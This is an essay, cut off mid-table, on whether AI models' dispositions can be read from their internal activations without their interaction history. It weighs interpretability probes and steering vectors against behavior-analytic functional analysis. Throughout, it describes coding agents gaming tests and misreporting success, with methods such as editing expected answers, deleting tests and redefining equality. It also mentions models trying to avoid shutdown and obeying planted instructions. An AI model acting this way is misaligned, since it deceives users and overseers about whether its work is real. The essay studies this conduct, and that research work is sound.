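# Can a Model's Dispositions Be Read from Its Internal State Without Its Interaction History?

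## What counts as a disposition, an internal state and a history

A large language model is a neural network trained first to continue text, using a very large amount of writing, and then to act as an assistant. Developers, users and regulators want to know in advance what such a model tends to do, for instance whether it will refuse a dangerous request or admit a mistake. Mechanists hold that these tendencies are properties of the model as it is now, and that researchers can find them by inspecting the numbers inside it. Contextualists draw on recent philosophy of AI and on behavior analysis, a branch of psychology that explains behavior by its circumstances and consequences. They hold that inspection alone misses what a behavior is, because that depends on the past that shaped it and the situation it occurs in. Much of the disagreement depends on what one means by a tendency, the inside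 of a model and its past.

### A coding agent and a failing test

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it open files, change them and run programs. Suppose a user asks one to fix a bug in a project that has tests, which are short programs that check whether the code gives the right answers. One test fails. After a few failed attempts to fix the code, the agent instead changes the test's expected answer to the one the faulty code returns, reruns the tests and reports that they all pass.

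Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used a language model to judge 8,600 real coding sessions. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then marked the conversion as complete. More than half of the sessions came from a public collection, and the judge found severe cases of overselling success in 1.8% of those.

The edited test alone shows at most that the agent cheated once, and the agent may not have cheated at all if the test was wrong. To tell whether it is disposed to cheat, we would need to know what it would do in other situations, most of which have not come up, such as when the test is plainly right, when the user has forbidden edits, when the bug is easy, or when it is working on somebody else's project next week.

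### Fragile glass

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way if certain conditions hold, whether or not they hold now. Glass, the usual philosophical example, is fragile even while it stands untouched in a cupboard. McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, distinguishes the fragility from its manifestation, shattering, and from the circumstance that brings out that manifestation, being struck. The simplest analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) is that an object is disposed to M when C if and only if it would M if C were the case. For the agent, M might be editing the test, and C might be failing to fix the code while the test file is editable.

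Everyday terms for dispositions can leave M and C unspecified. "Fragile" does not specify a blow, and "disposed to cheat" specifies neither the temptation nor what form the cheating takes. The encyclopedia entry contrasts such terms with explicit ones, like "disposed to break when struck", that state both the condition and the outcome. Testing whether an agent is disposed to cheat requires first turning the everyday term into an explicit one, and two people may do so differently.

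Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird pointed out another problem for the simple conditional. A fragile glass inside packing material would not break if someone struck it, though most people would still call it fragile. The packing masks the disposition by blocking the process that leads from striking to breaking, without changing the glass itself. In an example from *On Dispositional Masks*, bubble wrap masks a glass's fragility even if nobody ever drops the glass. We therefore cannot tell from the record of events alone whether a disposition is masked, and the same limit applies to an agent's clean record.

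Software offers many ways to mask a disposition. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave agents programming tasks with tests that contradict the written specification and told them to follow the specification, so any pass had to come from cheating. When the tests were made read-only, with any edits undone before scoring, editing a test no longer produced a pass. Agents could still write code that recognizes the test and returns the expected answer, or redefine equality so that every comparison succeeds. The restriction masked a disposition to edit tests, but agents could still show a broader disposition to pass by any available means.

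Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two commercial models with identical weights, the numbers that training fixes. Fable, which is open to the general public, has additional safeguards that block certain requests in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted customers. The philosopher David Lewis held that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. On his view, Fable would have the same dispositions as Mythos, and the safeguards would only keep some of them from showing, as packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen would answer that a packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without the packing. Some dispositions do seem to depend on surroundings. In Sydney Shoemaker's example, a key stops being disposed to open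 a front door once the owner changes the lock.

For models, we can resolve this problem by specifying whether the disposition belongs to the weights alone or to the weights and safeguards together. A customer cares about the weights and safeguards together, while someone who worries that a thief might copy the weights, or that a safeguard might fail, cares about the weights alone. The two can give opposite answers about Fable and both be right, because they are describing different things.

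Models also do not respond the same way every time. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman allow for such variation by counting an object as disposed to respond in way M under condition C if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the cases in which C holds. Safety testers already report proportions of this kind. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs by this measure. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is very hard to say what a proportion of cases is when the cases are endless and some matter more than others.

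How strongly a model is disposed to do something can depend on which cases are counted. Zhong and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 one set of impossible tasks with four versions of the instructions. In every version, they told it not to modify the tests. In the loosest, they also asked it to pass all the tests, and it cheated on 92% of tasks. In the strictest, they told it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, and it cheated on 1%. A single cheating rate for "impossible tests" would therefore mostly reflect how often the testers used each prompt.

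All of these are standing dispositions. "It refuses requests of this kind" is a claim about requests that nobody has sent yet, and it can be true of an idle model. "It is about to refuse" describes a state that lasts a second or two. A model can have either without the other. A model that reliably refuses to help with weapons is not about to refuse anything while it writes a recipe, and a model that is about to refuse may be reacting to an odd turn of phrase that it will never encounter again. Likewise, showing that the agent edits tests whenever it gets stuck takes evidence from many more situations than showing that it is about to edit this test.

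### From tokens to the next token

To say where either kind of fact might sit inside a model, one needs a rough picture of the machine. Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer does two things: it brings in information from earlier tokens, a step called attention, and it transforms the result at each position separately. It adds what it has computed to the vector that came in. This running vector, to which layer after layer adds, is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities:

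p(next token | tokens so far, weights)

The surrounding software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. An answer, or an edit to a test file, comes out one token at a time.

A network's activations are the numbers it computes between input and output, including the residual stream. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), the weights ("parameters" in the paper) implement learned algorithms that transform the activations step by step into an output.

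The key–value cache holds the information about earlier tokens that attention uses. For every token, each layer computes a key, which works roughly like a label, and a value, which is the content behind the label. When the model processes a new token, it compares a query from that position with all the earlier keys and blends the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best. Later tokens cannot change the keys and values of earlier ones, so the software stores them instead of recomputing them at every step. The cache is a kind of working memory, but the model could recompute all of it from the same tokens and weights.

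A model's internal state is its weights together with the activations it has computed, including cached ones. A safeguard that blocks a finished answer stays outside the model, like packing around a glass. The strict prompt that brought GPT-5 down to 1% works differently, because it changes the activations at every later step. It therefore alters the model if "the model" means the whole internal state, but if the term means only the weights, the prompt is part of the circumstances, like the force of a blow to the glass. The two camps often misunderstand each other on this point because mechanists sometimes use "the model" for its weights and sometimes for its activations in the middle of a conversation.

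*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) divides an agent into a language model and a harness. The model takes in a context and returns text, but never acts by itself. The harness is the ordinary code around the model. It starts a history with the user's task and sends that history to the model along with a list of tools. If the model's response contains a tool request, such as to open a file or run the tests, the harness executes it, adds the response and the result to the history, and sends the longer history back. The loop ends when a response contains no tool request. The harness may also require the user's permission before it carries out certain actions.

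Much of what steers an agent therefore lies outside the model, in the repository and in any notes or plans the agent has written to files. These outlast the cache. If the agent edits the test on Monday and a new session opens the project on Tuesday, Monday's activations are gone, but the false expected answer is still in the file, and the model will read it as part of the task.

### Two histories

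The word "history" covers both training history and context. Training history is the data, prompts and rewards that produced the model's present weights, in the order they came. Anthropic describes the usual sequence as a first stage of training on a broad mix of public, private and synthetic data, then further training toward the behavior the company wants, with snapshots of the model taken along the way. Context is the text and tool results available to the model in the present conversation or task, and it acts through the activations. A user can normally scroll back through the context, but hardly anyone outside the developer can see the training history.

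A model's training and its context both affect its cheating. Zhong and colleagues ran different companies' models on the same tasks with the same harnesses. When Anthropic's Claude models cheated, they modified tests more than 79% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 spread their cheating over four methods. Since the tasks and tools were the same, the difference must come from the models, and ultimately from how their developers built and trained them. When the researchers let agents submit repeatedly and told them which tests had failed, the average cheating rate on one set of tasks rose from 33% to 38%, with no change to any weights. The researchers suggest that a model may be more inclined to cheat after honest attempts have failed.

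Training affects a model through its weights, and context affects it through its activations. A mechanist can therefore argue that the model's present internal state already contains whatever the past has contributed, but contextualists dispute this.

### Probes and steering vectors

Mechanists have two basic tools, the probe and the steering vector. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. To make one, researchers run the model on examples with and without the property, record the activations at a chosen layer, and fit a simple rule that separates the two groups. The rule is often a direction in activation space, and the further an activation vector extends in that direction, the stronger the probe's reading.

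Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, built a probe for almost exactly the test-editing case. They used 103 transcripts of an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, working on impossible coding tasks, including 42 in which it cheated successfully. A second language model labeled stretches of about a sentence as cheating, declining to cheat, or neither. For cheating and declining separately, the researchers averaged the residual stream over the labeled stretches and subtracted the average for the rest of the same transcript to get a direction. The two directions overlapped, apparently because both kinds of sentence tend to occur when the model is deciding what to do and about to act. Subtracting the declining direction from the cheating direction removed what they had in common and produced the final probe. The quality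 of the labels limits the probe, and the labeling model agreed with human annotators well but far from perfectly (an F1 score of 0.784, where 1 is full agreement).

Meek and colleagues tracked the readings token by token and saw that they became volatile shortly before the model mentioned a cheat or carried one out. They hypothesize that a sudden spike gives better warning than a high average. Such a spike looks much more like a sign that the model is about to edit the test than a sign of a standing tendency to edit tests.

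A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or remove from a model's activations to see how its behavior changes. The same direction can also serve as a probe. If h is the residual stream at some token and v is the direction, plain steering replaces h with h + s·v, where s sets the strength. Meek and colleagues also used a gentler method, which measures how far h points along v and removes only the amount above a threshold, leaving the activations at most tokens unchanged. They report that steering reduced cheating substantially without a comparable loss of ability.

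A probe shows that the activations carry information about cheating, which the model may or may not use, whereas steering shows that changing the activations in a certain way changes what the model does. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, observe that the strict sense of "mechanistic" requires a causal claim, like the one steering supports, although many researchers now apply the word to any study of a model's internals. They also recall that critics found that some early probes seemed to extract more from random vectors than from trained ones.

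### What the question can mean

The question of whether one can read a model's dispositions from its internal state without its history combines three questions, which may have different answers.

One question is whether someone who sees only the activations, and not the transcript, can predict the agent's next act, such as editing a test. A monitor needs this prediction to step in before the agent acts. Even without the transcript, the monitor has some indirect access to the context, which has already shaped the activations it reads.

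Another question is whether inspection can reveal what the same weights would do in other contexts, such as with a different user, under a stricter prompt, or three hours into a harder task. Sharkey and colleagues set roughly this goal for their field when they define understanding a network partly as using knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs. This question is about a standing disposition, but the available activations come from only one of these contexts.

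The last is about what an act is for. The agent may have changed the expected answer to make the test pass, to correct a test that was wrong, or because the user had asked for it earlier in the conversation. Behavior analysts call this the function of a behavior and identify it by the conditions and consequences that maintain the behavior. An honest correction and a cheat can change the same line in the same way, so someone could predict every edit the agent will make and still not know which are cheating.

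## The case for reading dispositions from activations

Training and context can affect a model's next token only through its weights and activations. Mechanists therefore conclude that anyone who wants to know what the model tends to do should study those weights and activations. They also use records of past behavior, but as evidence about this mechanism.

Behavior alone can fail to reveal a model's dispositions, because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe a network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, in which 9 + 5 makes 2. Early in training, it memorized its examples. Later, it computed the sums by mapping the numbers onto a circle and adding them there. Both versions get the training examples right, but only the later one gets new sums right. A tester who used only the training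 examples would miss this difference in their dispositions.

Researchers also have far better access to a model than psychologists have to a person. In the 1970s the philosopher Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out a stranger's beliefs and desires from behavior and speech alone. According to the technology news site The Decoder, David Lewis replied with a thought experiment in which the interpreter knows all the physical facts. Someone with a model's weights is close to the position of Lewis's interpreter. They can record every activation, rerun the model from the same point, and change one number to see what happens. Outsiders can do this only with models whose developers publish the weights, such as Qwen, Gemma and gpt-oss.

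Having all of a model's activations is still far from knowing what they mean. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss Othello-GPT, a model that learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves. Researchers trained probes to read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. A probe could do this by recovering the list of moves and computing the board from it, even if the model never computed the board. The researchers therefore edited the activations to encode a different board. The model's moves changed to fit the new board, even when they were illegal on the real one.

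Goldstein and Levinstein conclude from such experiments that language models have robust internal representations, but they leave open whether the models also have robust dispositions to act. The mechanist needs both, and dispositions are harder to establish. As David Chalmers points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), knowing which concepts are active in a system does not tell us its goals, because believing that a war has broken out is very different from wanting one. Similarly, a high reading for "cheating" in a coding agent might mean that it plans to edit the test, or that it has noticed somebody else's edit. Friedman and Duede (2026) go further in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, arguing that such methods are too fragile unless researchers ground them in behavior.

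### Directions for traits

Persona vectors are directions in activation space that represent character traits, such as sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) or a tendency to make things up. Runjin Chen and colleagues named them in 2025.

To make one, researchers have a model answer the same questions under two instructions, one asking for the trait and one asking for its opposite. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) did this for altruism in a small open model, Qwen 2.5-7B. A second model rated every answer from 0 to 100, and the study kept only pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the other one less. It then ran the kept answers back through Qwen and averaged the activations over all the tokens of each answer. At any given layer, the persona vector is the difference between two averages:

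v = mean activation (answers with the trait) − mean activation (answers without it)

Because the questions are the same on both sides, what they contribute should largely cancel.

A reading is the projection of an activation h onto the vector v, computed as h·v / |v|. The model computes activations for the last token of the prompt before it writes its answer, so a reading taken there can be used to forecast the answer, provided the direction keeps the same meaning throughout the conversation. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses projections to estimate a score from 0 to 100 for each of five standard personality traits, such as extraversion.

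The same vectors can steer the model. In *PERSONA* (2026), answers showed more of a trait the more strongly the researchers steered toward it, and less when they steered away. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested steering on 53 traits in two open models. It classed a trait as natural if the model already showed it strongly, steerable if the model did not but the vector brought it out, and intractable if the vector failed or the researchers could not make one. In Qwen3-8B, 24 traits were natural, 28 steerable and one intractable. Seventeen of the traits concerned how a clinician treats patients, and a psychologist who had not seen the results judged seven of these desirable and ten undesirable. Six of the seven desirable traits were natural, and all ten undesirable ones, such as premature reassurance and overstepping a patient's boundaries, were steerable.

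The steerable traits matter most to a mechanist because ordinary testing could easily miss them. They might count as masked dispositions, like the fragility of a packed glass, but the researchers brought them out by adding a vector to the residual stream at every step, which never happens in normal use. A wooden table also breaks if hit hard enough, yet we don't call it fragile. Steering shows that the weights can produce a clinician who oversteps boundaries, but we would still need to know whether anything a patient might type would do the same.

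The trait "evil" makes a better case for inspection. The other model, gpt-oss-20b, refused to play an evil character, so Zeng and colleagues had no evil answers to average. They instead took a vector from a fine-tuned variant and added it to the original model, which then showed the trait, although its written reasoning still contained some refusals. The original model could evidently respond to the vector, but the usual method could not have found it from that model's own answers.

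Persona vectors also suggest a way to track how fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) changes a model. The method is to run the model on the same prompts before and after fine-tuning, subtract the average activations, and measure how far the shift extends along each vector. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) shows why these shifts are hard to interpret. It compared 24 versions of a small Qwen model, each fine-tuned toward a different trait, with the original on 50 neutral prompts. About half of each shift lay along a single direction shared by all versions, which seems to indicate only that fine-tuning took place. After the researchers removed that direction, the shifts for behaviorally opposite traits, such as caring for humans and acquiring resources, were no more opposed than those for random pairs of traits.

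By contrast, *PERSONA* found that vectors made from prompts point in strongly opposed directions when the traits are opposites. The fine-tuning result comes from one layer of one small model, but it suggests that directions found by prompting may not reliably show what training has changed.

### Turning activations into sentences

Researchers can build a persona vector only for a trait they have already thought of. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require them to choose traits in advance. Anthropic uses this method to audit new models. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a single activation vector where a word would normally go and writes a few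 short passages about it. The second, the reconstructor, predicts the vector from those passages alone. If the passages leave out something important, the reconstruction will be worse.

The score is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for text that leads to a closer reconstruction. This goal doesn't require the text to make sense to people, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. The researchers therefore first trained both models on readable summaries, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and added a penalty that helps keep the text readable. Further training raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8. Paraphrasing the text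 or translating it into French lowered the score only a little, but would have lowered it much more if the meaning lay in a private code.

Editing the verbalizer's text can also steer the model. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the verbalizer's text mentioned a rabbit before the model began the second line. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the text, changed its rhyme and food to match, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations. About half the time, the model ended its line with "mouse" or "house". The activations that the verbalizer described therefore contained at least part of the plan for the rhyme.

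The method can also separate two explanations of the same output. A user asked Opus 4.6 to do some arithmetic with a tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. From the transcript alone, this could be deliberate concealment. The verbalizer's text suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces how earlier activations contribute to an output, confirmed that the model had relied more on its own early answer than on the tool's.

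They looked for that confirmation because the verbalizer makes things up. Given a passage on Korean history, for example, it named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. It is more reliable about general themes than about details, and a claim that recurs over several tokens is more likely to be true. Researchers can check its claims about a passage against the text, but they have no such check for its claims about the model's plans. Since the verbalizer is a capable language model, it may infer things that the activation does not contain.

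### Predicting the rest of an answer

A stronger test of the mechanist view is whether activations can predict behavior before it happens. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues tried this in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026), using four open reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. They studied six behaviors: preferring a small reward now to a larger one later, seeking wealth, trying to avoid shutdown, complying with harmful requests, obeying instructions planted in the input, and siding with a user who is in the wrong.

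The researchers first gave each model every prompt ten times. Depending on the model and the behavior, between 23% and 88% of prompts produced the behavior in some responses but not in others. To find where in a response the outcome was decided, the researchers cut each response off after every sentence, had the model finish it at least ten times, and counted how often the behavior occurred. They then labeled each sentence with the probability of the behavior from that point on. Small differences in wording could change this probability a lot. In response to one harmful request, a model complied 70% of the time if it began with "Okay, so I need to", but only 40% of the time if it began with "Alright, so I need to".

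They then trained a linear probe to predict these labels from the residual stream at the end of each sentence, with 100 prompts per behavior for training and another 100 for testing. The probe was 64% to 91% accurate at predicting whether the behavior was more likely than not, and its accuracy exceeded 70% in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and behavior. Its probability estimates were typically off by 10 to 20 percentage points when the models wrote freely, and by 20 to 30 on multiple-choice questions.

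For every model and behavior, the probes' probability estimates beat always guessing the behavior's average rate, so the activations contained information about what the model would do. Accuracy alone is weaker evidence because it can be high whenever one outcome is much more common than the other. Without steering, for example, gpt-oss-20b obeyed planted instructions in 85% of its test answers, so always predicting obedience would have been right 85% of the time.

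Kortukov and colleagues also trained the same kind of probe on final answers alone, which is how researchers commonly build steering vectors. This probe was much worse at predicting the outcome from the reasoning. The gap narrowed toward the end of the reasoning and disappeared in the answer, where the behavior was already present. They explain that a probe trained on answers learns to recognize a behavior in text the model has already written. Halfway through the reasoning, the model may not have written a refusal yet, and it represents its tendency to refuse differently. The probe was also trained without any reasoning text, which may account for part of the gap.

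Persona vectors are also averages over finished answers, so a vector that detects sycophancy very well may still predict it poorly.

The researchers also used similar probes to control the models. They had a model write ten candidates for each sentence and kept the one with the highest or lowest predicted probability of a given behavior. Qwen3-14B normally chose the smaller, immediate reward 26% of the time. This rose to 77% when they kept the candidates with the highest predicted probability of that choice, and fell to 4% when they kept those with the lowest. The model wrote every candidate itself, so it could have reached any of these outcomes without interference.

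### The prompt's share of the forecast

He and Jiralerspong (2026), in *Context-Answer Metamodels*, made their forecasts even earlier, after the model has read the prompt but before it begins to answer. They took prompts from real chatbot conversations and had Qwen3.5-9B answer each one four times. They averaged the activations at a middle layer over each answer, and then over the four answers. They trained a second network, which they call a metamodel, to predict this average from Qwen3.5's activations while reading the prompt. They scored it with R², which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than always guessing the overall average. After training on 500,000 prompts, the best metamodel scored 0.88 on new prompts from the same source, and 0.76 and 0.72 on two unfamiliar sets. Another version predicted fairly well which prompts would lead to the most varied answers.

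Answers on the same topic probably have similar activations even when the model behaves differently in them, so an accurate forecast of activations may still be a poor guide to behavior. He and Jiralerspong therefore trained probes to recognize unwanted behavior, such as deception, in real answers, and applied them to the forecast activations. For all four groups of behavior, this method was more accurate than predicting the behavior directly from the prompt's activations, though sometimes only slightly.

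Their last experiment raises a problem for the mechanist. They gave the prompts to an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, and used its activations to forecast other models' answers. With 100,000 training prompts, the R² for Qwen3.5's answers was 0.81, compared with 0.86 from Qwen3.5's own activations. For Gemma 4, a Google model with a different tokenizer and training, it was 0.82, compared with 0.85 from Gemma's own.

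Qwen2.5 has no access to Gemma's dispositions, but its activations encode the prompt, and that seems to be most of what the forecast needs. The metamodel learned what was particular to Gemma from Gemma's answers to 100,000 prompts. Those answers are a record of Gemma's behavior, which is the kind of evidence that contextualists want.

A mechanist can reply that the prompt is one of the conditions that bring out a disposition, so any forecast should depend heavily on it. Two fragile glasses from different factories break under the same hammer, and models that learned from similar text may likewise share many dispositions. A model's own activations also helped more than the scores suggest. Forecasts from Qwen3.5's own activations left 14% of the variation in its answers unexplained, about a quarter less than the 19% left by forecasts from another model's activations. Much of the variation may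 also come from the topic, which any model can pick up from the prompt. He and Jiralerspong tested for signs of behavior only in forecasts from Qwen3.5's own activations, so we do not know whether forecasts from another model's activations would contain them too.

I think the most informative test would use prompts on which two models behave differently. If the mechanist is right, a model's own activations should predict its behavior on those prompts much better than another model's activations do. Kortukov and colleagues' probes come closer to such a test because they can distinguish two responses to the same prompt. But those responses also differ in wording, and the researchers did not check whether another model given the same text would predict the outcome equally well.

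How much the prompt explains also depends on the behavior. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured twelve models on nine evaluations, each covering a range of situations, and tested how well one could predict the situations in which a model would show a behavior most often. For reward hacking (gaming a test or scoring system), a model's rates had a correlation of 0.89 with the average of the other models' rates, so the models tended to cheat most in the same situations. On two sets of tasks that tested whether agents followed a policy, the correlations were only −0.09 and 0.38. Inspecting a particular model is most useful in cases like these, where other models' behavior is a poor predictor of its own.

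### Asking the model

Models' descriptions of their own behavior are a poor guide to what they do, though asking for them would take much less work than reading activations. Blandfort and Pawar described situations to models and asked how often they would behave in a certain way. The answers had a correlation of just 0.04 with what the models did. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but their answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their own behavior better, with a correlation of 0.28, and other models' answers about themselves reached 0.35. When the models had only a description, their estimates of their own harmful behavior were on average 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for AI agents in general.

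This result may help the mechanist's case, since a model's account of itself is clearly no substitute for inspection, but a further experiment fits that case less well. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models to predict features of their own next response to a single prompt, such as its second word. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on new kinds of questions rose from 46% to 74%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its behavior across situations hardly changed (0.18 to 0.19). The other three models also got better at predicting single responses but improved little or not at all at describing their general tendencies, so the two abilities appear to be separate.

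Blandfort and Pawar offer a hypothesis to explain this. While a model processes a prompt, its activations already contain information about the response it is about to give, and training only has to connect that information to words. How often the model does something across many situations is implicit only in its weights, which determine how it would respond to each situation, and is not in any single set of activations. If they are right, a probe on one response can reveal what the model is about to do, but finding a standing disposition requires either running the model in many situations or learning to read the weights. They propose testing this with a probe trained to predict a model's overall rates from its activations, but have not yet done so.

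## The case that behavior must be understood through history and context

If no single set of activations contains a standing disposition, the obvious course is to run the model in many situations. Contextualists have a further reason to do this. They think even a perfect description of what happens inside a coding agent as it edits a test would leave out what the edit is for. This view comes from mid-twentieth-century philosophy and psychology, and clinicians developed its best-known experimental method for patients who injure themselves.

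### Machines and historic events

In *World Hypotheses* (1942), Stephen Pepper argued that large philosophical systems each take some familiar thing as a model for everything else. He considered four such systems reasonably adequate, including mechanism and contextualism. The model for mechanism is a machine, which we understand by taking it apart and seeing how the parts act on one another. The model for contextualism is the historic event, by which Pepper meant an act happening now, in its setting.

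Pepper's example is writing the sentence "A period will be placed at the end of this sentence." When the writer reaches "end", the word's meaning depends on the "period" already on the page and the "sentence" still to come. We can break the sentence into words, the words into sounds and the sounds into vibrations. Each step has some bearing on the original, but the later ones lead away from what the writer was doing. Pepper concluded that no analysis of an event is final or complete. An event can be analyzed in many equally revealing ways, and only a practical purpose determines which to follow and when to stop.

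Mechanists, in Pepper's sense, assume that a complete analysis into parts is possible. Interpretability researchers don't have to assume this, but Sharkey and colleagues come close when they hope to predict a network's behavior on arbitrary inputs from its mechanisms.

*Contextualism*, an introduction from the Association for Contextual Behavioral Science, a society of psychologists, gives a more everyday example. People brush their teeth to prevent decay, because they remember a painful visit to the dentist, or because they are getting ready for a date. The movements may be the same each time, but their purpose depends on earlier events.

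### The rat and the lever

The psychologist B. F. Skinner made it possible to study this kind of history in a laboratory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* describes the standard example, in which a hungry rat presses a lever while a light is on, and food appears. The rat then becomes more likely to press the lever the next time it is hungry and the light is on. Skinner's three-term contingency consists of the antecedent (the light), the response (pressing) and the consequence (food). A consequence that makes the response more frequent is a reinforcer. Because reinforcers are defined by their effect, nobody can tell in advance what will reinforce a behavior, and food sometimes fails to do so even when an animal is hungry. Experiments are likewise needed to find out whether a passing test reinforces anything in a coding agent.

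Skinner accepted that inner states exist but wrote that they are "not relevant in a functional analysis". If we say that a rat pressed a lever because it expected food, we still have to explain the expectation, and Skinner thought the explanation would lead back to the rat's earlier trials. He treated thoughts as behavior that happens inside the skin and has the same kinds of causes as any other behavior. He also held that physiology could clarify the link between environment and behavior but not alter it.

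According to Wille and Lange (2022), in *Potential Contributions of Behavior Analysis to Research on Pro-environmental Behavior*, most behavior analysts don't deny that mental or physical mechanisms cause behavior. They want another type of explanation, one that shows how consequences have selected a behavior over an individual's lifetime. For example, psychologists have long tried to explain why people who say they favor green products often don't buy them. Wille and Lange see little to explain, because talking about green detergent and buying it are two behaviors with different consequences. Friends may approve of the talk, while the purchase costs money. A behavior analyst would be equally unsurprised by Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models' descriptions of themselves hardly match what they do, since training may well have rewarded the two separately.

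### What makes an analysis true

Steven Hayes and other behavior analysts later gave this practice an explicit philosophy, functional contextualism. Its unit of analysis is the act in context, and its test of truth is "successful working", meaning that an analysis is true insofar as it helps someone achieve a goal. Other contextualists may want only to appreciate a single event, as a historian might, but functional contextualists want to predict and influence behavior. The Association for Contextual Behavioral Science's *Functional Contextualism* treats these as a single goal, so an analysis that predicts behavior but gives nobody a way to change it is incomplete. *Skill Breakdown and Symbolic Relating*, a study of athletes who choke under pressure, explains that in mechanist psychology a theory is instead true to the degree that it corresponds to the world. Two people who apply these different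 standards can disagree about whether the same probe explains anything.

Functional contextualists prefer to study the environment partly for a practical reason. A therapist or teacher can change someone's attitudes only by acting through that person's environment, so an explanation in terms of attitudes or brain activity gives them little they can use.

This reason doesn't carry over to language models. Meek and colleagues reduced an agent's cheating by changing its activations without changing the task. A direction in activation space can therefore meet the functional contextualist's test for a good variable, because it both predicts and influences behavior. A contextualist could accept this and still point out that most people who use an agent control only its instructions, tools and tasks. Someone can also steer an agent away from cheating without learning what keeps causing it.

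### Three reasons for the same blow

The best argument for looking at consequences comes from the treatment of self-injury. Some people with developmental disabilities hit or bite themselves, sometimes badly enough to do permanent damage. The form of the behavior is little guide to why it continues. Hitting oneself may bring attention, end an unwelcome task, or produce a sensation the person seeks. The right response depends on which of these maintains the behavior. Comforting a child after every blow could strengthen a habit maintained by attention, while letting the child off a lesson could strengthen one maintained by escape.

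In 1982, Brian Iwata and colleagues published a method they called functional analysis for finding out what maintains a person's self-injury. *Understanding Self-Restraint in Neurodevelopmental Conditions* lists its four main conditions, which therapists alternate: attention, demand, alone and play. In the attention condition, the therapist responds only when the person self-injures. In the demand condition, the therapist sets tasks and allows a break after each self-injury. In the alone condition, nobody is there to respond. In the play condition, which serves as a comparison, the person has company and toys and faces no demands. A high rate of self-injury in the attention condition suggests that attention maintains the behavior, a high rate in the demand condition suggests that escape from tasks does, and a high rate in the alone condition suggests that the sensation itself does.

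The conditions need to differ as little as possible. In one condition of *Pre-Treatment Assessments to Identify Treatment Components for an Adolescent*, therapists stayed close to a boy called Gerard and did nothing except block his blows. The attention condition was identical, except that therapists responded to each self-injury with 30 seconds of tickles, back scratches and lively talk. Sessions can be short, and those in *Minimizing resurgence of destructive behavior using behavioral momentum theory* lasted five minutes.

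The frequency of a behavior can vary greatly between conditions. *Management of Severe Developmental Regression in an Autistic Child* describes a boy who could spend ten minutes in his mother's arms with only three brief bouts of hitting himself, of seven, five and three blows. When she refused contact, he hit himself more than forty times a minute. He also hit himself during lessons and when he was alone, so his clinicians suspected that escape and sensation played a part as well. The same behavior can evidently have several functions in one person.

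### A functional analysis of the coding agent

The coding agent raises the same problem, because an honest correction can look identical to a cheat. Actions that look different, such as deleting a test, rewriting its expected answer, and writing code that recognizes it, may also serve the same function.

Krieg (2020), in *A Contextual Behavioral Account of Culture*, gives a useful template for stating a function: a behavior functions to produce a certain consequence when a certain antecedent is present. Nodding, for instance, functions to keep a speaker talking during conversation. To find such a relationship, Krieg compares how often a behavior occurs overall with how often it occurs under a particular antecedent or consequence, then changes those conditions to see whether the behavior follows. For the agent, one hypothesis would be that editing the test functions to make the tests pass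 when attempts at an honest fix have failed. Researchers could test it against its rivals by running the agent many times in the same repository under conditions like these:

| Condition | What the agent encounters | What the result would show |
|---|---|---|
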